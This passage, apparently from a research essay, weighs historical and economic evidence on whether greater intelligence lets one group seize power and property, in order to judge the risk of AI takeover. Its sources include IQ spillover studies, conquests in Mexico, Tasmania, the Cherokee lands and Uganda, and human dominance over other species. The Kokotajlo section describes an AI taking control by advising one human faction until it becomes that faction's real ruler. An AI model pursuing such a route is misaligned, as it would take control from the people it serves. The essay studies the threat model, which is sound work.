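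Several readers objected, as Yudkowsky did, that differences among humans tell us little about a much larger gap in intelligence. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, great power may require a minimum level of ability, as the best-paid jobs in Finland seem to. Another pointed out that an AI system could talk to every voter individually, and so might win people's trust in a way no politician can.

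Copying is a bigger problem for the comparison with Trevithick. He had to persuade investors, workmen and customers to join him, but an AI system could work with thousands of copies of itself and might need the trust of far fewer people. Patel had made a similar point in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes, writing that people overlook the collective advantages AI systems will have because they are digital, such as copying and merging. So he doesn't deny that AI systems could become powerful, and the readers' objection partly supports his claim that groups matter most. Copies would still need computers and electricity, which people currently own, and they would tend to share blind spots.

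### Why a nation's scores seem to matter more than your own

Patel takes his claim about groups from Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University. Jones's *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011) reports that people who score 15 IQ points higher than others in their country earn about 15 percent more. Between countries, a 15-point difference in average scores goes with 150 percent more output per worker. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015) describes the same puzzle for a single point, which goes with 1 percent more income within a country and 6 percent more across countries.

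Jones writes in *Hive Mind* that countries in the top tenth of test scores are about eight times as rich as those in the bottom tenth. If each point went with 1 percent more income, a country would have to score about 210 points higher than another to be eight times as rich. At 6 percent a point, the gap would be about 36 points.

If the larger figure reflects cause and effect, most of the benefit of one person's ability goes to other people. A simple equation that fits both numbers is:

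log income = constant + 0.01 × own score + 0.05 × national average score

Someone who gains an IQ point earns 1 percent more, but if everybody gains a point, everybody earns about 6 percent more. In a country of ten million, one person's extra point raises the national average by only a ten-millionth of a point, but the tiny benefits to everyone else add up to 5 percent of an average income. A person on average pay therefore keeps about a sixth of the value she adds, and economists call the rest a spillover.

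Jones suggests several ways this could happen, including through cooperation. He collected results from dozens of American experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more at universities where the average score on the SAT, an admissions test, was 100 points higher. He also argues that people with higher scores are more likely to support the market-oriented policies that he thinks make countries prosperous, though his evidence comes from an American opinion survey.

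*Hive Mind* describes two experiments at Vanderbilt University which suggest that ability helps people create value more than it helps them claim a larger share of it. When students haggled over the price of tin, those with higher test scores got no better deal. When they negotiated a complicated contract between a shopping-mall developer and a department store, pairs with higher average scores found terms that made the whole project worth more.

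Teamwork could produce a much larger effect. The economist Michael Kremer named his "O-ring" theory after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, because in some kinds of work a single mistake ruins the whole product. Suppose fifty workers each do one step, and each gets it right 95 percent of the time. Only about 8 percent of the products (0.95⁵⁰) will work. Replacing one worker with someone who gets it right 99 percent of the time raises output by 4 percent, but replacing all fifty raises it nearly eightfold.

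If all work were like this, employers would compete hard for careful workers, and pay within a country would vary far more with ability than it does. Jones therefore adds a second, "foolproof" kind of work, in which a weaker worker produces somewhat less. If able people do both kinds, the foolproof work holds down their pay. A firm run by AI could use a copy of its best system for every step.

### Patience and a country that owns everything

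Jones links intelligence to saving, citing a review of two dozen studies, almost all of which found that people with higher scores were more patient. In a standard growth model where countries can lend to one another, the most patient country eventually owns all the world's capital. The interest rate settles at the lowest level at which that country will keep its savings. At that rate, every other country prefers to spend now, so it borrows against more and more of its future income.

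In this model, the most patient country ends up with the wealth, whatever its ability and without stealing anything. A country that saves would eventually own a more intelligent one that doesn't. Jones finds some support for this in a survey of students. Across ten economies in and around Asia, the ranking by patience had a correlation of about 0.7 with the ranking by holdings of US government debt relative to the size of the economy. This is weak evidence, since central banks buy much of that debt to manage exchange rates. No country has come close to owning everything, partly because savers die, their heirs may be less patient, and indebted governments sometimes refuse to pay.

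### What is wrong with the national scores

Jones's estimate of 6 percent per point relies on poor data. Its national averages come from a database first published in 2002 by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research* (Sear, 2023) reports that Lynn and Vanhanen based Angola's figure on 19 people and Eritrea's entirely on children in orphanages. BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'* reports that they based Somalia's on one study of children in a refugee camp. Lynn never published a method for choosing studies, and a review of research in sub-Saharan Africa found that the samples he left out tended to have higher scores.

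Errors like these don't cancel out. If a researcher uses orphanages and refugee camps in poor countries but ordinary classrooms in rich ones, scores will rise with national income even if people everywhere are equally able. Sear also argues that no test allows a fair worldwide comparison, because every test puts people with little schooling at a disadvantage. Jones replies that many of the Asian samples are large and that the national estimates agree fairly well with international school tests. This suggests the ranking isn't random, but it doesn't show that a gap of 10 points means the same thing everywhere.

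Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that Sear has listed 174 studies that use the data and has written to 18 journals about them. So far, journals have retracted two of the studies. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) describes the retraction of one of them, a 2010 study of infectious disease and national IQ that Jones cites as an example of research using the database. A colleague of Lynn's has since updated the database, but the statistician Jelte Wicherts says the new version inherited many of the original flaws.

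Lynn used the figures to argue that races differ innately in intelligence. Even carefully collected average scores can't support that claim. As Warne (2022) points out, a score doesn't measure inborn potential, and a gap between countries can come from differences in schooling, unfamiliar kinds of questions or faults in the test.

### School tests and economic growth

International tests of mathematics and science are a sounder measure, because pupils in different countries answer the same questions in their own languages. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2009) combined twelve such tests given between 1964 and 2003. The United States took part in all of them and also tested its own pupils regularly, which let the researchers put every country's results on one scale. They compared the scores of 50 countries with those countries' economic growth from 1960 to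 2000.

Differences in years of schooling and initial income explained a quarter of the variation in growth. Adding test scores raised the share to three quarters, and years of schooling no longer mattered. Scores one standard deviation higher, measured among individual pupils in rich countries, went with growth 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points a year faster, depending on the other factors included. Over 40 years, that would make a country 1.6 to 2.2 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Mexican pupils, on average, scored about one standard deviation below those in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

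The effect is still 1.3 points a year without East Asia's fast-growing countries, so they don't account for all of it. But the tests leave out children who aren't in school, and the 50 countries aren't a random sample of the world because they chose to take part.

### How riches raise scores

Wealth can also raise test scores. Jones, who wants governments to try to raise them, describes a good deal of evidence for this. He calculates that lead in children's blood may have lowered their scores by an average of 15 points in one part of the Philippines. In an experiment in Pune, India, taking zinc for ten weeks increased the number of correct answers on Raven's matrices by 15 to 25 percent. Natural experiments in rich countries suggest that each extra year of school adds 1 to 4 points. Average scores in rich countries rose by 2 or 3 points a decade during the twentieth century, which researchers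 call the Flynn effect. Families and neighbourhoods affect learning too, and IZA World of Labor's *For long-term economic development, only skills matter* suggests that they may matter even more than schools.

The effect of income on scores could produce a steep link between the two even if scores had no effect on income. Suppose each doubling of a country's income raises its average score by 5 points through better food, medicine and teaching. A country that scored 15 points higher than another would then be eight times as rich. An economist who mistook the effect for the cause would conclude that each point raises income by 15 percent.

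Jones answers that East Asian countries already had high scores when they were much poorer, and that the scores didn't jump as the countries became rich. This is a reasonable point, but it relies on Lynn's data and doesn't rule out that poverty lowers scores elsewhere.

Hanushek and Woessmann test in several ways whether higher test scores raise economic growth or growth raises scores. Scores from before 1985 predict growth between 1980 and 2000, although only 22 countries have the necessary data. The link with growth also remains when they look only at differences in scores associated with features of school systems that growth probably didn't create, such as external final exams. However, the exams are only loosely related to scores, and countries that have them may be better governed in other ways.

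Their comparison of immigrants in the United States is cleverer. People from high-scoring countries earned more, but only if they had gone to school in their home country. Since the researchers compared people of the same origin, a shared culture can't easily explain this. The result is good evidence that skills raise a worker's own pay, but we can't learn much from it about spillovers.

Jones reports that average wages in the United States differ by only about 20 to 30 percent among immigrants from different Asian countries, far less than incomes differ between those countries. Migrants aren't typical of their home countries, but the comparison still suggests that most of the difference in income between countries depends on where people work. Able neighbours may be one reason location matters. Better machines, roads and courts are others, and they may have little to do with test scores.

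A population's skills probably raise growth, but nobody knows how much of the benefit spills over to other people. In earlier work with Dennis Kimko, which Jones quotes, Hanushek himself thought that simple comparisons between countries overstate the effect of test scores.

### How much inventors keep

The case for spillovers from inventions is stronger. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as extra profit or pass it on through lower prices. According to the NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. That figure excludes the normal return on their investment and risk.

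He estimated that innovators keep 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and that these extra profits then shrink by 20 percent a year. If an invention saves society $100 million every year, its owner gets $7 million in the first year but less than $1 million in the eleventh. For savings that last indefinitely, the overall share is:

share kept = 7% × d ÷ (d + 20%)

Here d is the annual rate at which we discount future gains. A rate of 9 percent gives Nordhaus's 2.2 percent. A lower rate gives a smaller share, because customers keep benefiting long after the extra profits end.

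Profits from an invention shrink because patents expire, competitors find ways around them, and someone eventually invents something better. Copying information also costs much less than producing it. From 1811, a monthly report in Cornwall listed how much work each mine's steam engine got out of its coal, so any engineer could see which designs were best and build something similar. Once several companies can make the same thing, each has to cut its price to keep its customers.

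The share of value that innovators keep varies greatly between industries. Weather forecasters can keep almost none of the benefit of a better forecast, because the knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of theirs. The value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. On Nordhaus's figures, that rise would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created, but his estimates justified a rise of only about $400 billion. His data end before the rise of social networks. It can be hard to win users away from a service that all their friends use, so today's technology companies may keep more.

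A small share of the benefits can still become a large share of the wealth. Customers get most of their gain as cheaper goods, which they use up, while a company's owners get theirs as money they can invest. If inventions produce $10 trillion in benefits and their owners keep $220 billion, customers are much better off, but they don't necessarily own any more than before.

### Buying, copying and taxing

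We benefit from other people's ability when we can buy, copy or tax the results. All three would be less reliable with AI. People need an income to buy even cheap goods, and if machines did all the work, someone without property or a pension might have none. Competitors can imitate an AI system that a company sells to the public, but they would find it much harder to imitate one that the company used only for itself. That would help the owners of the automated firms that Patel expects.

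A government can tax whatever a company keeps if it can enforce its laws against the company, but it also needs some reason to spend the money on everyone else. In the nineteenth century, British governments gradually gave more of their own people the vote, and later spent more on schools and pensions for them. Indians also paid taxes to British rulers but had almost no say in how the money was spent.

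## Conquest and expropriation

Britain could tax Indians without their consent because it had already conquered them. In the four cases here, one group took much or nearly all of what another had: Spaniards in Mexico, British colonists in Tasmania, white Americans in the Cherokee country, and Idi Amin's government in Uganda. Depending on the case, the takers were better armed, better organised, more numerous or more resistant to disease. These advantages are not evidence that they were more intelligent, because muskets and immunity to smallpox work equally well for people of any intelligence.

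### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. His licence allowed him to explore and bring back captives, but not to conquer. In August 1521 he took Tenochtitlan, the Mexica (Aztec) island capital of more than 200,000 people.

Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. His most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Mexica for decades. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that the Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then offered them soldiers, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Hundreds of thousands of other people helped Cortés by not defending the capital,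 according to Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*. Publishers Weekly's review of the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects "a civil war between natives".

Smallpox arrived in April or May 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, which had come to arrest Cortés, and reached the Mexica capital that autumn. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, compared accounts in both languages and concluded that the death rate was well above Europe's but below the 50 percent that some writers give. The disease killed Cortés's allies too, including the Tlaxcalan ruler who had kept his people loyal when the Spaniards were losing. Among the Mexica it killed Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of the city in June 1520 and reigned for only eighty days. New Mexica rulers usually secured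 obedience by raiding subject towns, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do that before Cortés began winning the towns over one by one.

Cortés's judgement also mattered. The historian Fernando Cervantes points out in Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders* that Cortés had noticed how much the island city depended on imported supplies. He came back with thirteen small warships built for the lake and starved the city.

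Carballo argues that the Spaniards, who were 1 percent of the army, ended up ruling the country because their allies misjudged what they were joining. Mesoamerican empires took tribute from defeated cities but generally left them their own politics, religion and economy, while Spain was starting to build an empire it would control directly. The Spaniards could also bring more men, horses and guns from overseas, while epidemics kept shrinking their allies' armies.

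Even so, the conquered kept much of what they had at first. Conquistadors mostly received the right to collect tribute and labour from particular towns, not ownership of the land. Indigenous towns, or *pueblos*, held legal jurisdiction over their territory, according to *Territorial Rights for Individuals, States, or Pueblos* (2022). One of them, Tepetlaoztoc, sent the king an illustrated petition for lower taxes and protection from abusive colonists. Tlaxcala remained semi-autonomous for the rest of the century. Some families still own land that their ancestors defended with maps in colonial courts, as Mexico News Daily's *Not by sword but by pen* reports.

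Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. Guive Assadi told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that this simply made the territory easier to run. *Cacicazgos coloniales*, a Spanish-language history, likewise describes recognizing the native elite as a practical tool of early colonial administration. Assadi wrote *The case for AI property rights* and works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

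Ordinary communities often did worse. Many lost their land or most of their people during the sixteenth century, and only a few of the more powerful ones kept their land, according to *The Promised Land*. As epidemics emptied villages, Spaniards took over fields that no longer had enough people to farm or defend them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, grouped Cortés with two other conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He took the emperor hostage at their first meeting and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that had their own cannon.

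Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even if it has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows little about the region, and has leaders who are fighting one another. An AI system might therefore be able to take over without miraculous weapons, for example by advising one human faction against the others and gradually becoming that faction's real ruler.

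To show that weapons alone don't explain the conquests, he asks whether 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He doubts it, and thinks experience made much of the difference. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro spoke to Cortés before he left for Peru. The Incas had heard nothing about the fate of the Aztecs. An emperor of ordinary ability who knew what had happened to Moctezuma would probably have kept Pizarro at a distance, so this part of the explanation concerns information more than intelligence. In a conflict with AI, people, like the Incas, would have no earlier example to learn from, although the AI would have none either.

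Kokotajlo wrote the post from Wikipedia articles, then recorded predictions and read a long nineteenth-century history to test them. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he estimates that Cortés would still have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 percent, partly because Cortés had controlled Mexico through its captive emperor for months before the disease arrived. He also found that the Mexica had gathered much better information about Cortés than he had expected. He later said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. One reader objected that the book was badly out of date and recommended Restall.

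In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that vastly outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. In a later book, according to Kirkus Reviews, he gives most of the credit to indigenous leaders who had been waiting for a chance to rise against Moctezuma. This refutes the legend of 500 men against millions, but it weakens Kokotajlo's argument less, because that argument already relies on diplomacy. A small party joined a large coalition and ended up controlling it, and an AI system with human allies might do the same.

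His Portuguese case is weaker than he suggests. He writes that Afonso had completed his plan to control the ocean's trade by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that year, and merchants later carried large quantities of spices past it to Egypt. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak*, according to the publisher's summary at the London Review Bookshop, that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period, deferred to strong Asian and African states, and dominated the sea largely because land-based rulers took little interest in it.

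Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts for each success, though some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose men Cortés had defeated and recruited in Mexico, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only a handful survived. Hernando de Soto spent three years wandering through what is now the southeastern United States with about 600 men but made no lasting conquests. The Spaniards did not defeat the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. They succeeded fastest against empires that had one ruler to capture and many resentful subjects to recruit.

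### Tasmania after 1803

In Tasmania, the colonists came much closer to taking everything. Most historians estimate that between 3,000 and 8,000 Aboriginal people lived on the island when the British settled it in 1803. The British made no treaty and paid nothing for the land. Governors granted the best grassland to sheep farmers, who used convicts as workers, and by 1830 the island had about 24,000 colonists.

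Lyndall Ryan's *Tasmanian Aborigines* (2012) and Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014) describe a guerrilla war in Tasmania that was at its worst between 1824 and 1831. It killed more than 200 colonists and at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the settled districts in a long line to trap the remaining bands. The operation cost about £30,000 and captured two people. The colonists had the advantage because they could replace their losses and their opponents could not, rather than because they outwitted them.

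Over the next few years a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded or forced most of the survivors to leave. The colony sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast. Most died there, mainly of disease, and by 1847 only 47 were left.

Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which total expropriation was clearly rational for the takers, and he attributes this to an enormous gap in technology. In *The case for AI property rights*, he writes that the Tasmanians had lost almost all technology during 12,000 years of isolation and were like a human group from half a million years ago. He told Filan that they may have been unable to fish or light new fires, though he acknowledged that some of this is disputed.

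Part of this account comes from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who found in the 1960s and 1970s that fish bones and bone tools disappear from Tasmanian sites a little under 4,000 years ago. But Tasmanians may have stopped eating fish without forgetting how to catch them, and they continued to dive for shellfish and crayfish. Rebe Taylor (2008) re-examined the historical records in *The Polemics of Making Fire in Tasmania* and found only very weak evidence that they couldn't make fire. The comparison with half a million years ago is wrong because Tasmanians were modern humans whose ancestors had reached the island about 40,000 years earlier. They built bark canoes and managed the land with fire, which helped maintain the open grassland that the sheep farmers wanted.

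The war in the east ended through negotiation, although Assadi also says that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Henry Reynolds and Clements, in *Tongerlongeter* (2021), tell the story of an Aboriginal leader who fought the colonists for years. On the last day of 1831, he and 25 others, all that remained of two nations, agreed to stop fighting and went to Hobart to meet the governor. In 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that they had given up their country under an agreement and had not been prisoners. No written treaty survives, so historians can't be sure what Robinson had promised. Arthur himself came to think that failing to make a treaty at the start had been "a fatal error". The colonists could have negotiated decades earlier, but they had little reason to while they were getting the land for nothing.

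The interview also contains two smaller errors. Assadi says the Tasmanians were exiled to Baffin Island, which is in Canada. He also describes them as basically extinct, apart from a small mixed population, but thousands of people in Tasmania today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands or from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island. In 1995 the state parliament returned twelve pieces of land, a tiny fraction of the island, to the Aboriginal community.

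### The Cherokee, 1827 to 1838

The Cherokee had most of the legal protections that the Tasmanians lacked. Treaties with the United States guaranteed their territory in Georgia and neighbouring states. In 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on the American one, and the next year they started a newspaper, printed partly in their own script. Many were farmers, and a few owned mills and plantations worked by slaves.

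Georgia responded by extending its laws over Cherokee land, declaring Cherokee laws void and barring Cherokees from testifying against white people. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which the House approved by 102 votes to 97. The Cherokee and their supporters went to the Supreme Court, which held in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and distributed the land by lottery that year. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee gone, did not step in to protect them.

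In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in the west. The elected chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with some 15,000 names, nearly as many as there were Cherokees in the east. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, by a one-vote margin. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the nation and forced about 16,000 people west. By the usual estimate, around 4,000 of them died.

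The $5 million was far from adequate payment. By Bleakley and Ferrie's estimates, Georgia's lottery parcels alone were worth between $8.5 million and $13.1 million. Settlement may have raised those values, and the Cherokee also received western land, but the payment was supposed to cover their territory in every eastern state.

Cherokee removal is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a shared legal system protects the weaker party. Assadi replies that removal was not rational for the United States. He thinks Thomas Jefferson had a better plan: tribes would adopt modern farming, need far less land, and sell the rest under some pressure. He says this was working with the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it out of racism and white settlers invaded their land, which gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and to fight.

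Jefferson's policy was less of an alternative than Assadi makes it sound. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would eventually buy out all Indian land claims within the state. The next year he wrote privately that the government should be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt at its trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay what they owed. The Cherokee had also begun adopting new farming methods in the 1790s, before Jefferson became president.

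Assadi is right that removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought it for almost seven years, and about 1,500 American soldiers died. The historian Claudio Saunt, in *Unworthy Republic* (2020), estimates that the federal government spent about $75 million on removing Indigenous people in the 1830s and took in nearly $80 million from selling their land. By those figures the Treasury roughly broke even. But an expropriation can be a bad deal for a country and still enrich the people who end up with the land. Taxpayers funded removal and soldiers fought for it, while the lottery winners paid only a small fee.

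The Cherokee could appeal to American law, but they had almost no influence over the officials who enforced it. They couldn't vote Jackson out or testify in Georgia's courts, and no white voter expected to become a Cherokee. American retirees, by contrast, vote in large numbers and have children working throughout the police and the courts.

Several hundred Cherokees in the mountains of North Carolina, who lived outside the nation's borders, managed to stay. Their ally William Holland Thomas, a white merchant whom their chief had adopted, lobbied the government for them and bought land for them in his own name. This fits Hanson's argument that friends among the stronger group protect the weaker one, though it probably helped that few planters wanted steep mountain land.

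### Uganda, 1972

In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had seized power in a coup the year before, gave Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave. They were about 1 percent of the population, mostly families of Indian origin, and they owned much of the country's trade and industry. The British had steered them into commerce by restricting where Africans could trade and keeping Asians from buying most farmland, so their success is not a measure of intelligence. But their expulsion shows that resources don't always move towards the more economically successful group.

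The Asians expelled from Uganda shared a legal system with the people who expropriated them, and thousands held Ugandan citizenship. Officials rejected many of their citizenship papers on technicalities. Most families left with about £50 and a few suitcases. According to Jan Jelmert Jørgensen's *Uganda: A Modern History* (1981), the government handed out 5,655 firms, farms and estates, 96 percent of them to individuals. Many of the new owners were soldiers or friends of the regime, and few had run a business before.

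Jørgensen's figures show manufacturing output falling by about two-thirds, from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979. Amin's violence, the oil crisis and a war with Tanzania also contributed. Amin could still gain from the expulsion because the property helped him reward the army, on which his power depended. Later governments invited the Asians back and returned thousands of properties. Many who had gone to Britain had meanwhile built new businesses there, having lost their property but kept their skills and connections.

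### When the takers left something

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Shared law | Separateness | Force | Cost to the taker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | None before the conquest; Spanish courts afterwards | Separate states, with some marriages between elites later | Huge allied armies, horses, steel and ships, helped by smallpox | Hundreds of Spanish lives, then a shrinking workforce |
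| Tasmania | British law on paper, hardly ever enforced for Aboriginal people | Almost complete | Far more colonists, with guns | More than 200 colonists' lives and heavy public spending |
| Cherokee | Treaties and a favourable Supreme Court ruling | A separate nation, with some intermarriage | Georgia had about 30 times as many people; federal troops | High for taxpayers and soldiers, low for lottery winners |
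| Uganda | Full, including citizenship for many | Separate schools and little intermarriage | The army | Contributed to a collapse in industry |

How separate the groups were fits the outcomes better than whether they shared a legal system. In all four cases the takers could easily tell who was in the other group, so they had little reason to fear that their own property would be taken next. Cost did not prevent any of these expropriations, largely because the people who decided on them or received the property did not pay most of it.

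Much of the remaining difference comes from what the takers needed from the other group. Spaniards in Mexico wanted tribute and workers, so they left villages enough land to live on and kept native nobles in place to collect the taxes. Assadi notes that the British in India also let some royal houses keep their lands. He says an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the Mongols not to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture by showing them how much tax they could collect. (The story comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü's life, not from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, where Assadi places it.) Tasmania's sheep farmers already had convicts to work for them, and Georgia's planters had slaves, so they wanted the land without the people on it and took nearly all of it.

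AI systems that could do all the work would have no more need for human labour than those farmers had for Aboriginal labour. They would also avoid Amin's mistake of giving factories to people who couldn't run them, because the AI systems might already be running the factories.

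## Humans among other species

Tasmanian Aboriginal people and British colonists belonged to the same species and could negotiate with each other. The gap in ability between humans and other animals is far larger than any between groups of people, and no law binds both sides. If a big enough lead in intelligence lets one side take everything, the effect should be easiest to see between humans and other animals.

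### What mammals weigh

Animals have no net worth, but biologists can compare groups by biomass, the total weight of all their living members, which is a rough guide to how much food and land each group uses. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the carbon in every major form of life. It put humans at 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock at 0.1 and wild mammals at 0.007. On those figures, people and their livestock make up about 96 percent of all mammals by weight.

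A later census, *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), gives live weight instead of carbon. An animal's live weight is about six times the weight of its carbon, so the table shows the 2018 figures multiplied by six. The shares come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which counts pets with livestock.

| Group | 2018 estimate (million tonnes) | Later estimate (million tonnes) | Share of all mammals |
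| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 360 | 390 | 36% |
| Livestock | 600 | 630 | 59% |
| Wild mammals | 42 | 60 | 5% |

The figure for wild mammals is the least certain because researchers had worldwide population counts for only about 6 percent of land species and used a statistical model for the rest. Critics used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, while the census has about 20 million for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues replied that the critics' method gives implausibly large populations, and that ten species account for about 85 percent of the 55 million tonnes (*Reply to Santini et al*, 2024). Even with the critics' number, wild mammals would make up only about 9 percent of the total.

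Wild animals made up almost all land mammal biomass 100,000 years ago, when Our World in Data estimates the total at about 120 million tonnes. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated animals combined. Their total weight has since fallen to about 60 million tonnes. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do today.

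Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total weight of mammals has roughly quadrupled since before humans spread, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was. An owner can get richer even as her share of a growing economy shrinks, but wild mammals declined both in total weight and as a share of all mammals, largely because people hunted them and farmed the land they lived on. The early figures are rough, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, people who cite them have largely ignored the uncertainty. If there were more large early herbivores than the estimate assumes, wild mammals have declined even more and the total weight of mammals has grown less.

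By weight, the balance is much less one-sided outside the mammals. Humans make up about 3 percent of the carbon in animals and 0.01 percent of the carbon in all life. Termites weigh about as much as humans, and fish more than ten times as much. But weight doesn't measure control, since cattle also outweigh the people who control them. Legal control is more one-sided, because people or their governments claim almost all the land, including the land where termites live. Yet a termite colony can thrive on a farm if the owner has no use for what it eats. The animals that lost most either needed the same land as farmers or, like whales, were valuable to people when killed.

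### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people could end up in the position of those animals. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he reasons that our intelligence gives us power over other species, so if we build systems with superhuman intelligence, we will have to find a way to keep power forever over something more powerful than ourselves. He calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his description of gorillas as having "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

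Russell defines power as the ability to achieve your objectives whatever others want or do. A machine can harm people without hating them if it is highly competent and people have specified its objective badly. Loggers, miners and farmers likewise cleared forests where gorillas lived without having anything against gorillas.

The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains, which Rwanda shares with Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, grew from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, largely because governments and conservation groups protect them. Rwanda charges most foreign tourists $1,500 to spend an hour with a gorilla family, but people decide how to spend the money the gorillas bring in.

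The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the reasoning in more detail in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), where he calls it the second species argument:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

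The history of other species is relevant mainly to the last step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. He gives more weight to the fact that people decide how to build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. This advantage helps only if developers can tell what goals their systems have learned.

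### What a lone genius can do

Grace questions whether individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that people shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from money, communications and other ways of working together. So a machine that was only as clever as one person, with no access to any of this, would achieve almost nothing.

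Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, makes the full case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but apparently didn't know all the steps that make it safe, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich also describes an experiment in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

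Population figures fit this account. About 5 million people lived on Earth 10,000 years ago, and more than 8 billion do now, about 1,600 times as many. Human brains have not grown in that time, so bigger brains did not cause the increase.

Neanderthals are an even closer comparison, because their brains were about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived in Europe. Researchers disagree about the reason, but Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which would have made it harder to recover from deaths and to pass on what they learned. We can't tell from their disappearance whether modern humans were individually cleverer.

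Grace also warns against comparing one AI system with a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took more than 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Someone twice as clever as anybody else earns more and so can buy more technology, but not technology that is twice as good. If AI systems sell their work in the same economy, much of the benefit will spread to other people, as it does with inventions.

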